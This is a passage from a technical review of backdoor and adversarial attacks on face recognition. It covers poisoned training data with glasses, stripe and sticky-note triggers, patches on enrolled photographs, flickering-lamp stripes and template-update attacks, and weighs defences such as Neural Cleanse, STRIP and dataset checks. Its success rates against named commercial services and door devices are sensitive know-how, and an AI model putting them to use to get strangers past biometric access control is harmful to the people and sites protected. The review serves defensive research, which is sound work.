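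The formula includes the anti-spoofing check only once, although both the accomplice and the intruder have to pass it. If each gets one attempt and their results are independent, the chance of success falls from 19.8% to about 4%. The higher figure is more accurate if the accomplice can keep trying during enrolment or if the clerk enrolling them is lenient.

The choice of anti-spoofing network could decide whether an attack worked. The table gives survival rates for otherwise identical systems.

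| Backdoored part | Trigger | With AENet | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced features | Strong stripes | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector, imaginary face | Strong stripes | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Detector, imaginary face | Solid square | 32.5% | 1.9% |
| Anti-spoofing network | Pasted glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Embedding network | Corner square | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Embedding network | Stripes | 71.3% | 68.4% |

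Several combinations support Le Roux and colleagues' conclusion that a single backdoored network is enough to compromise a whole system. But an attacker who guesses the wrong anti-spoofing network can do badly, as the first row shows.

They also tried adding a picture-quality check before the anti-spoofing step, and the survival rate for the corner square rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. A check that only removes pictures cannot have this effect, so something else must have changed between the two tests, and both figures are weak evidence about whether quality checks help.

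### Backdoors in the face detector

An attacker can backdoor the detector so that it detects a particular pattern as a face. The accomplice enrols with the pattern in front of the camera, and the intruder later shows the camera the same pattern. The system crops the pattern out of each picture and compares the two crops instead of the people's real faces, so it finds a match.

Another attack makes the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth. Le Roux and colleagues trained the detector with these points rotated by 30 degrees. The alignment step then produces a crooked picture of a kind absent from the later networks' training data, and an unpoisoned embedding network may give many crooked faces similar embeddings. With strong stripes as the trigger, MobileFaceNet matched 98.3% of the pairs that got past the AENet anti-spoofing check.

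Attackers planted these backdoors by poisoning 5% or 10% of the detector's training data, and when tested alone the backdoors succeeded up to 99.3% and 99.6% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to label anyone with a false name, because detectors learn from boxes and points drawn on pictures. A firm could therefore miss these backdoors even if it carefully checks who is in each photograph.

### Glasses and the check for a live person

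Only the attacks on the anti-spoofing networks used glasses. Le Roux and colleagues pasted the glasses from the Berkeley study onto pictures of spoofed faces, such as printed photographs, and relabelled them as live. With 10% of the training data poisoned, both anti-spoofing networks, when tested alone, accepted every spoofed face with the glasses. In a complete system, AENet accepted 86.6% of the spoofs with glasses and about 21% of those without.

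A backdoor in the anti-spoofing network could be more practical than one in the embedding network. The intruder could hold up a printed portrait of the director with the right glasses drawn on it. The anti-spoofing network would accept the portrait as a live person, and an embedding network without a backdoor might then recognise the director. The attack would not require an accomplice to enrol or the director to be in anybody's training data.

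The survival rates don't measure this, because they count matches between different people who are both wearing the glasses. The useful figure would be how often a printed portrait with the glasses matches an ordinary enrolled photograph of the same person. Embedding networks usually match faces correctly despite glasses, so this rate could be high, but a real camera would also have to capture the printed glasses clearly enough to trigger the backdoor.

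Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, planted a backdoor in an anti-spoofing network without visible glasses or false labels. They subtly altered photographs of live people to hide features from a picture of one spoofed face, so that the trained network would accept that spoof as live. In the best cases the attack succeeded 100% of the time, but it required replacing 50% or 60% of the live training images. In a harder test, it succeeded only 43.33% of the time with 80% of the images replaced.

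An attacker who can replace half of the live images has almost full control of the collection. In one of the two networks where the attack succeeded, the average error rate also rose from 12.68% to 19.06%, which a developer might notice. The attack with visible glasses needed much less poisoned data, but anyone looking through the pictures could spot the glasses.

### A sticky note on two different days

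Almost all of these results come from triggers that software added to pictures. To test a physical trigger on the embedding network, Le Roux and colleagues took 20 photographs of a beige sticky note held in a hand. They used cut-outs of the note to poison MobileFaceNet's training data, varying its appearance so that the backdoor would still work when the note looked different. When software added the note to pictures, the attack worked 100% of the time.

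Le Roux and colleagues then photographed ten people holding the note, nine times over two days, and ran the pictures through a complete system. About 70% of attempts to match two people succeeded when the pictures were from the same day, compared with about 20% when they were from different days. They attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

The 20% figure is more realistic because people rarely enrol and break in on the same afternoon. The note also failed if a hand covered two of its sides or if someone drew a large circle on it. Glasses stay in roughly the same place on the face, which should help, but light reflects off lenses and frames differently from day to day.

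A printed pattern that made the detector find a face where there was none was much more reliable, with a survival rate above 95%. The pattern that misplaced the facial features worked only intermittently in front of a real camera, and the researchers did not calculate its survival rate.

### Why the two studies disagree

Le Roux and colleagues present their attack as an advance on that of Voth and colleagues because it needs only poisoned data and no change to the loss. The attacker does need less control, but that doesn't mean poisoned data would link a trigger to a target, which is what Voth and colleagues were trying to do.

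The difference on clean photographs is probably due mainly to the size of the training set, which was 85,000 people compared with 100 at most. The margins used in training may also have helped the backdoor.

Le Roux and colleagues also used looser limits in their complete systems. Even with the unpoisoned MobileFaceNet, on which the corner square had almost no effect, 2.9% of different-person pairs matched, 29 times the rate in Voth and colleagues' worked example. When Voth and colleagues set the limit to let 1 in 10 different-person pairs match, their sunglasses missed only 3.6% of backdoor pairs. Some of the disagreement would therefore have disappeared if both teams had used the same limit.

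A glasses attack may fail on an open-set network because the target may not be in the training data. Poisoned images train the network to place anyone wearing the glasses near the embedding of a person in that data. If a firm buys a trained network and enrols its director afterwards, the director's embedding will usually lie elsewhere, so the glasses will move the wearer's embedding towards a stranger's instead. The attacker then needs an accomplice who enrols wearing the glasses, or a target who happens to be in the public photograph collection used for training.

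If the firm retrains the network on photographs of its own 200 employees, the training data will include the director, and the employee's 40 poisoned pictures could work much as they do in a classifier. But 200 people is close to the range in which Voth and colleagues found poor recognition, so the firm might discard the network before the attacker could use it.

A direct test would poison a large training set with photographs of people in real glasses, then compare new wearers with ordinary enrolled photographs of each target at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. It should include targets both in and outside the training data. Neither team reports such a test or breaks its results down by wearer or target.

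### Limits on photographs per person

Le Roux and colleagues recommend training embedding networks on large collections with many people and a cap on photographs per person, because the attack suddenly fails when the poison share drops from 0.05% to 0.01%. In a collection of 5.8 million photographs, a cap of 500 per person keeps the poison under any one name below 0.009%.

The maximum would be easy to enforce, but the safe level is based on one network and one trigger. The 57 poisoned images used at Berkeley would have been within the limit. An attacker could also spread the poisoned images over many names. Le Roux and colleagues tried this with randomly shuffled names, and two people with the corner square matched 100% of the time on MobileFaceNet alone but 2.4% of the time in a complete system. They don't explain the difference, so it is unclear whether spreading the images would defeat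 the limit.

They also propose removing suspicious people from the data during training. A backdoored name tends to be easier to learn than an ordinary one, because the network only has to detect the trigger. Every 500 batches, their program therefore removes the person the network recognises best, until it has removed ten. On all five kinds of network, the backdoor's success rate had dropped to zero by batch 3,000, and the finished networks recognised people about as well as normally trained ones.

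Losing nine innocent people out of 85,000 matters very little, but losing nine from a firm with 200 employees would be serious. The test may also have been easy for the method. If the poison share was again 5%, the target's name appeared about 51 times in every batch, while an average person's appeared about once in 83 batches. Counting the photographs under each name would then have exposed the target before training began.

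Le Roux and colleagues recommend using existing classifier defences for anti-spoofing networks, since these networks classify faces as "live" or "spoof". They also mention comparing the embeddings of several networks, at least one of which must be known to be clean. They did not test that method against their own attacks, and a firm with a network it knew to be clean could just use that network.

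## Backdoors planted through the enrolled photograph

Two people wearing the same pattern can match even if nobody has tampered with the network. An attacker can therefore leave the training data alone and get the trigger into the enrolled photograph instead. Let *v* be the enrolled person, *a* somebody else, *p* the trigger and *f* the network that produces the embeddings. The system accepts *a* as *v* when

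cos( *f*(*a* with *p*), *f*(*v* with *p*) ) ≥ δ

where cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction (it is 1 if they coincide) and δ is the operator's limit.

The attacker needs no poisoned training images, and one enrolled photograph can be enough. The photograph shows the person whose name it carries, so checking names against faces would not reveal the attack.

The attacker needs access to enrolment. At the firm with 200 employees, if an employee enrolled wearing the trigger, his friends would get in with his access rights, not the director's. To pass as the director, they would have to get the trigger into the director's enrolled photograph.

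### A printed patch over the eyes

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* reports the most extensive test of this attack, which it calls FIBA. The trigger is a printed patch over the eyes, not glasses. The researchers chose this position after covering different parts of the face in 1,000 pairs of photographs, each showing two different people. Covering the eyes and nose made the embeddings much more alike, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. A patch over the eyes hides much of what distinguishes two people and gives them a conspicuous feature in common.

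The researchers computed the pattern on one network, MobileFaceNet, then tested it on that network and five others by pasting it onto photographs. They made triggers for five enrolled people and tried each on 500 pictures of other people. When they computed the pattern from good-quality portraits, between 92% and nearly 100% of these pictures matched on the five other networks, compared with less than 1% without the trigger. When they computed it from three other photograph collections, between 52% and nearly 100% matched.

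The attack succeeds much more often when the trigger is in both photographs. The researchers also computed patches that only the intruder would wear, to match an ordinary enrolled photograph. The gap was largest in a test on a network that the pattern hadn't been fitted to, where these patches succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for FIBA.

The researchers did not test an ordinary object of the same size as a control, so part of FIBA's success may come from covering everybody's eyes with the same thing, as with the pasted glasses that Le Roux and colleagues tried on unpoisoned networks. Ordinary sunglasses worn at enrolment might therefore work on some systems, but neither study tested this with real glasses.

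### Five commercial services and three devices

For the physical test, five volunteers enrolled, each with a different trigger, and five others each wore printed copies of all five in turn, giving 25 pairs of wearer and enrolled person per service. The enrolled photograph was either an edited picture or a photo taken of the volunteer wearing the patch.

| Service | Pasted trigger | Worn trigger, edited photograph enrolled | Worn trigger, camera photograph enrolled |
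|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

Results varied widely between services. The researchers suggest that Huawei and Tencent may use more robust networks or some way of detecting attacks, but they could not examine how either service works.

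They also tested three access-control devices, all of which check for a live person. Each wearer could adjust the patch up to three times. The devices accepted 13, 25 and 5 of the 25 pairs. (The paper gives the first result as 42%, though 13 out of 25 is 52%. It also matches the device labels to manufacturers differently in two places, so it is unclear whose device did worst.) When the wearers also put on face masks, all three devices accepted all 25 pairs. The manufacturers advertise that these devices can recognise people in masks, but when the eyes and mouth are both covered, little of the wearer's own face is visible to offset the trigger.

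Even if the pairs were independent, 25 out of 25 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. Only five people wore the patches, so the result, like the one from the five friends at Berkeley, is weak evidence about people in general.

The paper gives no rates for individual wearers or enrolled people. Five successes out of 25 could mean that one wearer always got in, or that one enrolled person's trigger worked for everybody. In three illustrated examples of worn triggers, Alibaba's service returned similarity scores of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.56. The minimum for a match was 0.61, so the third example failed. Each enrolled person had a different trigger, so the differences in score could come from the pattern rather than the person.

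The evidence on lighting and angle is also weaker than the evidence from the physical test, because the researchers simulated changes in both by editing photographs. Success stayed above 95% in different lighting and above 85% at angles of up to 20 degrees. The paper doesn't report how much time passed between enrolment and the attempts to get in. That could matter, since the sticky note that Le Roux and colleagues used worked much less well on a different day.

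Even so, FIBA is more direct evidence about commercial products than the experiments with poisoned training data, in which researchers trained or retrained the networks themselves. It shows that some commercial systems would accept a stranger because of a shared patch. It doesn't show how many poisoned images it would take to plant a glasses backdoor in those systems, because their networks were never trained on the patch. The results may also be out of date, since the version of Alibaba's service tested dates from December 2019 and the researchers reported their findings to the companies.

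### Coloured stripes from a flickering lamp

FIBA needs an accomplice willing to enrol in a disguise. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried instead to put a trigger into an unsuspecting person's photograph.

The trigger is flickering light. Many cameras read a picture line by line, so a lamp that flickers fast enough leaves alternating bright and dark bands in the photograph. If the sensor reads 75,000 lines a second and the lamp flashes 300 times a second, each pair of bright and dark bands takes up 250 lines. People stop noticing flicker at about 70 flashes a second, so the room looks normally lit. Red, green and blue lights flickering out of step produce coloured stripes. The victim enrols under such a lamp, and the attacker later faces the camera under a similar one.

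In simulations, Li and colleagues added stripes to pairs of photographs of different people, treating one photograph in each pair as the enrolled one. They allowed up to three attempts. For the open network SphereFace, they set the match threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| System | Plain stripes | Coloured stripes |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 34.1% | 81.7% |
| Baidu | 16.8% | 88.1% |
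| Clarify | 65.3% | 85.2% |

With a real lamp, success fell to between 10% and 40%, depending on the phone, the recognition system and the kind of stripe. Five participants formed only ten pairs, so the best result, four pairs out of ten, is compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. No pair matched without the stripes. The lamp was about half a metre from the phone, and in a further test on one phone the attack failed completely at a metre and a half. Li and colleagues suggest that the stripes fell in different places in the two pictures and that automatic exposure changed their appearance.

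The lamp could in principle let a stranger pass as the director, which FIBA can do only if the director cooperates. But someone would have to get the director to enrol beside the lamp, and even then the attack would probably fail more than half the time.

Li and colleagues also retrained VGG-Face as a closed-set system after adding simulated stripes to 20 correctly labelled training photographs of the victim. With coloured stripes, the attack succeeded 89% of the time when the system covered 105 people and 86% when it covered 1,283. In the larger test, the 20 striped images made up about 0.04% of the training set.

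This seems to conflict with the results of Le Roux and colleagues, whose corner square hardly ever worked when they put it only on correctly labelled photographs of the target. But stripes change the whole face, and in that later study a different stripe pattern made most pairs match even on an unpoisoned network, so the retrained VGG-Face may not have needed to learn much.

### One enrolled face for several accomplices

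FIBA requires intruders to wear the trigger when the system checks their faces. *UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) requires a disguise only at enrolment. An insider enrols with a small printed patch that moves his embedding towards those of several accomplices, who can later pass as him without a disguise. The attack counts as a success only if all the accomplices match.

Wu and colleagues' study gives the clearest evidence among these studies that likeness can matter. They first ran a simulation with one insider and ten accomplices picked at random, and tried every combination. They then chose accomplices whose embeddings were close to the insider's and to one another's.

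| Accomplices | Chosen at random | Chosen for similar embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 22% | 87% |
| 3 | 3% | 69% |
| 4 | 0% | 52% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% |

The comparison is imperfect because the random test used one network, a patch on the cheek and a simpler search for the pattern, whereas the other column averages results from six networks and two photograph collections, with the patch near the eyebrows. But the patch's position can't explain much of the gap. A cheek patch still worked about 80% of the time for three chosen accomplices on a network very similar to the one in the random test.

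The difficulty is moving the insider's embedding far enough with a small patch. The geometric limit on how many people one embedding can match is not the obstacle, because it would allow 17 at the similarity of 0.24 required in the random test. Larger patches helped: with ten chosen accomplices, a patch of 15 × 15 pixels never worked on one network, while one of 35 × 35 pixels worked 70% of the time.

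On systems whose internals the attackers did not know, the highest success rate with two accomplices was 79%.

An attacker who can upload a file may not need a patch. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021), the attacker adds only faint noise to the registered photograph, yet on one network it matched 99% of the people tested, including some the attacker had not known about. This shouldn't happen on a network that spreads people's embeddings out well, so the figure probably reflects a weakness of that network.

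### Systems that keep learning the owner's face

Some systems update the stored reference after enrolment, so that they still recognise someone who ages or grows a beard. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) cites Apple's Face ID, which can add a new sample after a sufficiently good match. An attacker could exploit this by getting a series of pictures accepted, each a little less like the owner and more like himself, until the system accepts his bare face.

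The disguise in this study was a pair of brightly coloured glasses, with a new pattern for every step. Software drew them onto the attackers' photographs, and they covered 8.6% of the picture on average. Unlike the glasses in the Berkeley study, they only serve to change the stored reference, so the attacker no longer needs them once the attack has worked.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 random attacker-victim pairs on three networks, starting with ten genuine photographs of each victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The table shows the range across the three networks when the attacker knew which network the system used and all stored samples counted equally.

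| How the system compares a new face | After 1 added picture | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored samples | 1% to 4% | 9% to 20% | 77% to 97% |
| With the closest stored sample | 38% to 61% | 93% to 98% | 95% to 100% |
| With a boundary fitted around the samples | 6% to 9% | 35% to 54% | 81% to 94% |

The first two rows differ because adding one picture to ten samples moves their average only an eleventh of the way towards the new picture, and moving it halfway takes ten added pictures. If the system looks for the closest sample instead, a single picture near the edge of the accepted region extends that region at once.

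The systems also had fairly loose limits, with false match rates of about 1% to 3%, at least ten times the rate in Li and colleagues' simulation. A stricter limit would make each step harder.

Lovisotto and colleagues don't report whether attackers who looked like their victims did better. When the attacker knew the network and the system used the closest sample, the attack succeeded for almost every random pair of attacker and victim, so resemblance can't have mattered much. It may well have mattered when the attacker had to work from a different network and success fell to around 15%. Nearly all of those failures happened because the system never accepted any version of the glasses as the victim. That first step is ordinary impersonation without a backdoor, and Li, Khalil and colleagues found that resemblance helps with it.

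Lovisotto and colleagues also propose detecting the attack by checking pairs of consecutive updates, because the attacker's pictures all move the reference in the same direction, towards the attacker, whereas the owner's pictures vary more randomly. The check caught more than 99% of attacks by the time the attacker had added a second picture. Its error rate was 5% to 8% overall but 11% to 15% for owners in glasses or sunglasses, because these also shift the embedding in a consistent direction. The test also added the attacker's pictures consecutively. On a phone in daily use, the owner's logins would come between them, and the check might then miss the pattern.

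### Checks at enrolment

A poisoned reference is much easier to repair than a poisoned network, because the operator can delete the stored photograph and enrol the person again without retraining. Detecting the poisoning is harder, because the system may still recognise the enrolled person normally.

A guard who watches people enrol would stop anyone with a printed patch over their eyes. A survey in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* suggests that such supervision is rare, although most respondents were university students. The researchers advise companies to look for patches, check for a live person at enrolment and ask people to take off face masks. They also tried to train a network to resist their trigger, but its accuracy on ordinary faces soon fell sharply.

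A guard would not notice the flickering lamp, and automatic checks can miss attacks too. *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports a physical attack that uses a reflection between the face and the camera, based on a nineteenth-century stage illusion. It fooled face recognition while also evading checks for a live person and for photographs that blend two faces. The attack had a high success rate on five open-source recognition models. It does not plant a trigger in an enrolled photograph, but it suggests that those checks alone may not keep one out.

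## Detecting and removing a glasses backdoor

A firm that suspects a glasses backdoor can search its training photographs, examine the trained network, screen pictures from the door camera, or retrain the network on photographs it trusts. Researchers have tried all four methods, but mostly against triggers pasted into pictures with software. The main exception is the Chicago study, in which volunteers wore real sunglasses.

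### Counting photographs and discarding outliers

Every poisoned image is labeled with the target's name, so an obvious check is to count the photographs under each name, which requires only the list of labels. Chen and colleagues rejected this check because the number of photographs per person in their collection already varied widely. Their 57 poisoned images would raise an average person's count by only about an eighth, too little to stand out.

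Counting each person's photographs can reveal poisoning in a more uniform collection. A firm that takes exactly 90 photographs of each employee would notice that the director has 130, unless the attacker also deleted 40 of the real ones. The training data for the Chicago networks with ten names would also have failed this check, because at a poison share of 25%, the target had about 186 photographs and everyone else had about 43.

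The other data check at Berkeley was an outlier filter. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images, measured each image's pixel-by-pixel distance from that average, and discarded the 5% that were farthest away, or about 30,000 photographs in a collection of 600,000. The filter removed none of the poisoned images, whether they were noisy copies of a single photograph or faces with faint glasses.

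It assumes that a poisoned image looks unusual as a whole, and faint glasses don't make it so. Suppose the glasses have brightness *k* at some pixel, where clean photographs have average *x̄* and variance *v*. After blending at ratio α, the squared distance from the average at that pixel is typically

α²(*k* − *x̄*)² + (1 − α)²*v*

If *k* differs from the average by 100 and clean photographs typically differ from it by 50, this is 2,000 at α = 0.2, compared with 2,500 for a clean photograph. The faint glasses bring the picture slightly closer to the average because they are the same in every poisoned image. Solid glasses would give 10,000, so the filter might catch some of them, but Chen and colleagues report no such test. Real glasses are also solid, but backgrounds and lighting vary between photographs too and affect many more pixels.

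Their third defence, a network with frozen pretrained layers, gave no dependable protection either.

### Four published defences against worn objects

Wenger and colleagues identified seven defences and tested four. They left out two for lack of usable code and a third, fine-pruning, because it requires photographs known to be clean, which they assumed the victim doesn't have. They ran the original developers' programs on ten networks per object, each with a different target and a poison share of 25%.

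| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, networks flagged | Spectral Signatures, poisoned images caught | Activation Clustering, poisoned images caught | STRIP, triggered photographs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |

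Neural Cleanse's 10% detection rate for sunglasses comes from one network out of ten, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The sunglasses results for Activation Clustering and STRIP had standard deviations of 30 and 24 points, respectively, across targets, so a defender could do much better or worse than the average.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse examines a finished network. The defender needs the network's weights and some clean photographs, but no poisoned ones.

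For every name on the list, the program searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that name to any face. Most names should need a large patch, because it has to outweigh the features of many different people. A backdoor's target name should need a much smaller one, because imitating the trigger is enough. The program then scores how unusual each patch size is and reports a backdoor if a score is above 2.

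This works only if the trigger is small compared with the patches for the other names. Sunglasses cover the part of the face that these networks rely on most, so a patch that imitates them may be no smaller than one that paints in somebody else's eyes. Neural Cleanse flagged the stickers and the tape more often, which fits this explanation because both are small, but it never flagged the tattoos, which are also small. Ten names may also be too few to establish a normal patch size.

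### Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures

These two methods use the trained network to look for poisoned images in its training data. The defender needs the whole training set and access to the network's internal activity, but no trusted photographs.

Activation Clustering records how active each neuron in a late layer is for every photograph under one name, then sorts the photographs into two groups based on these records. If the network recognises the real director by the face and the impostors by the glasses, the two kinds of photograph should fall into different groups, and the defender can delete the suspicious group.

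Spectral Signatures uses similar records but looks for outliers. If *h*(*x*) is the record for image *x*, *h̄* the average under that name and *u* the direction in which the records vary most, the score is

((*h*(*x*) − *h̄*) · *u*)²

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains the network again.

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean images produce clearly different activity. Wenger and colleagues found that the activity overlaps when the trigger is a worn object. They measured the correlation between the activity for clean photographs and for photographs with the trigger, where 1 would mean identical patterns. For sunglasses, it was 0.60 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33 in the last fully connected layer. For the other objects, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 in the convolutional layer and from 0.48 to 0.74 in the fully connected layer. They suggest that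 a network already has features for real objects because these appear in clean photographs, whereas it must learn separate features for an artificial pattern of pixels.

The explanation is plausible, but these figures give it limited support. Wenger and colleagues report no correlation for a digital trigger to compare them with, and 0.33 is not a strong correlation. According to a caption, the figures come from a single network with a sunglasses backdoor. If so, the other five objects weren't triggers in that network, and their higher correlations don't show how it would have reacted to them as triggers.

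The large number of poisoned images may have contributed to the failure. At a poison share of 25%, about 77% of the photographs under the target's name were poisoned, so the average *h̄* lies much closer to the poisoned photographs than to the genuine ones. If the two kinds were a distance *D* apart, a poisoned photograph would score (0.23*D*)² and a genuine one (0.77*D*)², about 11 times as much. Spectral Signatures would therefore delete the genuine photographs first, even if it could tell the two kinds apart perfectly. At Berkeley, where about 11% of an average target's photographs were poisoned, a poisoned photograph would instead score about 65 times as much as a genuine one.

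The errors of Activation Clustering are consistent with this. It caught 47% of the poisoned sunglasses images, but across the six objects it also wrongly flagged between 58% and 74% of the clean images, which is less accurate than random guessing. Neither method has therefore been fairly tested against a glasses backdoor with a few dozen poisoned images in a large collection, which is the more realistic attack.

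A filter may not help much unless it removes nearly all the poisoned images. When Wenger and colleagues deleted the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged and trained new networks from scratch, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. Removing 41% of 143 poisoned images leaves about 84. If the filter removed no clean images, those 84 would still make up 16% of the training set, within the 15% to 25% that the researchers had found was enough for the attack to work.

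### STRIP

STRIP screens photographs at the door. The defender needs a stock of clean pictures, but neither the training data nor the network's weights. The program blends the new photograph with several random clean ones, gives each blend to the network and measures how much the answers vary. The usual measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability for person *k*. If a blend shows two ordinary faces, the network should be unsure. An even split between three people gives an entropy of 1.10, using natural logarithms. If a trigger is in the picture, the network should keep naming the target with confidence. With ten people, a probability of 0.95 for the target and the rest shared equally gives 0.31. STRIP therefore rejects photographs whose blends have suspiciously low entropy.

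Detection works only if the trigger remains visible after the photograph is blended with another face. A pattern of bright, high-contrast pixels remains visible, but Wenger and colleagues report that worn objects are harder to see after blending. The network then outputs a range of names, as it would for a clean photograph. The thin outline tattoo was the hardest trigger to detect.

At a 41% detection rate, STRIP misses an intruder in sunglasses more often than not. The researchers had set it to reject 5% of clean photographs, so a firm whose 200 employees enter twice a day would have about 20 false alarms daily. After a few weeks, the guard may well stop taking the alarms seriously.

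STRIP might do better against the Berkeley attack with faint glasses. A network that has learned to respond to glasses at a fifth of full strength should still respond when blending reduces them to half strength. Neither study tested this.

### Finding out which accessory is the trigger

Raj and colleagues designed a search specifically for accessories. It needs the network's weights, about 200 clean photographs and a library of pictures of things people wear.

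The program first looks for any change *r* to a photograph that makes the network name a given person *t*. It minimises, averaged over the clean photographs *x*,

ℓ(*f*(*x* + *r*), *t*) + λ₁ TV(*r*) + λ₂|*r*|

The first term is the network's loss for the name *t*. Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patches over scattered dots. The last term keeps the change small. The result is usually a coloured smudge that a person could not wear.

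The program then compares each accessory in the library with the smudge to find the position and size at which the accessory matches best. It pastes the accessory onto the clean photographs at that position and size and counts how often the network outputs *t*. The accessories that produce *t* most often are the candidates for the trigger.

Raj and colleagues tested the search on 50 backdoored DeepID networks trained on YouTube Faces. Each network's trigger was a different pair of sunglasses, hat, mask, bow tie or fake moustache. All the triggers were pasted into the images, at 20% to 40% strength in the 500 poisoned ones. The defender's library contained 50 similar accessories but none of the actual triggers, so a guess counted as correct if it matched the trigger's type and colour.

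| Test | Full search | Without the smoothness term | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accessory, library of 50 | 74% | 66% | 56% |
| One accessory, 101 other objects added | 68% | 60% | 38% |
| Two accessories worn together | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the correct answer was among the top five guesses. Brute force means pasting every object in many positions and sizes without making a smudge first. The advantage grows with the size of the library, though the last row covers only ten networks.

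The middle column uses the search step of Neural Cleanse, which gave useful clues here even though the full method flagged only one in ten of the Chicago sunglasses networks. The problem may therefore lie in how Neural Cleanse compares patch sizes, not in how it searches for the patch. This is only a guess, because the Chicago triggers were worn and the ones here were not.

In 92% of the networks, the best guess made the network label more than 80% of photographs as the target, even though the guess never matched the attacker's accessory exactly. Chen and colleagues at Berkeley found that the wrong glasses never worked, but they tried only a few pairs. Raj and colleagues searched 50 accessories for the most effective one, in the best position and size. Their result suggests that a defender doesn't need to own the attacker's glasses. If the program's best guess is red frames, the firm can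 buy several red pairs and have people try them on at the door, which is a more focused version of the prelaunch test with assorted glasses.

The search is much less reliable at telling whether a network has a backdoor at all. Raj and colleagues ran it on ten clean and ten poisoned networks and raised an alarm if any accessory worked on more than 80% of photographs for any name. This caught 94% of the poisoned networks, averaged over ten repetitions, but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

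Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors, in which an accessory makes a clean network identify the wearer as one particular person. This could happen if that person wears the same hat in every training photograph. An intruder could also exploit such a weakness, so the alarm has some value, but the firm can't tell from it whether anyone has tampered with its data.

### Asking vision-language models about suspicious photographs

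In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a picture, to look for poisoned images. Their system, TrueBiometric, gave each photograph to five commercial models from 2025 and asked about stickers, unnatural make-up, odd textures, and hats or glasses that looked digitally inserted. It treated the image as poisoned if at least three of the five models flagged something suspicious.

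They tested 100 images from each of three collections, two of faces and one of everyday objects. The triggers were make-up and patches added by software. Majority voting caught all the poisoned images, and it wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean images in one face collection and 1 of 83 in the other. Only 27 of the face images were poisoned. Even if they were independent, catching all of them would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 87%.

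This step is one of the easiest to use because the defender needs neither the network nor any trusted photographs. But it relies on the trigger looking out of place, and real sunglasses look natural in a photograph. More capable models wouldn't solve this. If they were asked only whether the person is wearing glasses, they would flag every employee who wears them.

TrueBiometric is also meant to repair the images it flags, by making small changes until a separate classifier assigns the correct name. The defender needs the true name for every flagged image and a classifier trained only on clean data. A firm that has both could correct the label or delete the photograph instead. The repair makes little sense when the system is identifying someone at a door, because it requires the name the system is supposed to provide.

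Wahida and colleagues report that the repair always succeeded, but they counted it as a success when the same classifier gave the correct name. The changes to the images were designed to produce that result, so it doesn't show that the trigger was gone. The changes were also sometimes large. In one of the face datasets, the most altered pixel in each image changed on average by a third of the full brightness range.

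The earlier *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) used a trained detector instead of general-purpose models. The detector learned to recognise the faint distortions that one method of hiding a patch leaves across a whole picture, and the system added random noise to the images it flagged. The attack success rate fell to at most 20%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 points. This method would not detect real glasses, because they don't leave these distortions.

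Real glasses can't hide that a photograph is filed under the wrong name. In the example of the director's door, 40 of the 130 photographs filed under the director show eight other people. A face recognition network from an independent source could compare each photograph with pictures of the director that the firm trusts. The trusted pictures should show the director without glasses, because Le Roux and colleagues found that identical pasted glasses can make two different people match. Dark lenses would make the comparison harder, but it should still catch many of the misfiled photographs. None of the studies described here tested this check on a glasses backdoor.

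### Comparing two networks

A second network can also help after training. Unnervik proposes running two face recognition networks side by side. Their embeddings aren't directly comparable, so a small additional model translates the first network's embeddings into the form the second uses. For an ordinary photograph, the translated embedding should be close to the one the second network computes. If a trigger moves a face towards the target in only one network, the two embeddings don't match.

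The method should work about equally well whether the trigger is worn or pasted. The second network must not have the same backdoor, so the firm can't train both on the same collection. Because sunglasses hide part of the face, they may also cause some disagreement between two clean networks. The firm would have to measure this before deciding how much disagreement is suspicious. Unlike the four Chicago methods, this one suits systems that compare faces with enrolled photographs, because it works on embeddings.

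Unnervik's other method compares the weights of a suspect network with the usual weights of clean ones and treats large deviations as a warning. The defender needs a set of clean networks but no photograph of the trigger.

### Retraining on trusted photographs

If the firm has some photographs that no attacker could have tampered with, it can try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. *Fine-tuning* means training the finished network a little longer on these clean photographs. Before fine-tuning, *fine-pruning* runs clean photographs through the network and deletes the neurons that stay inactive, because neurons that serve only the backdoor should be inactive when there is no trigger.

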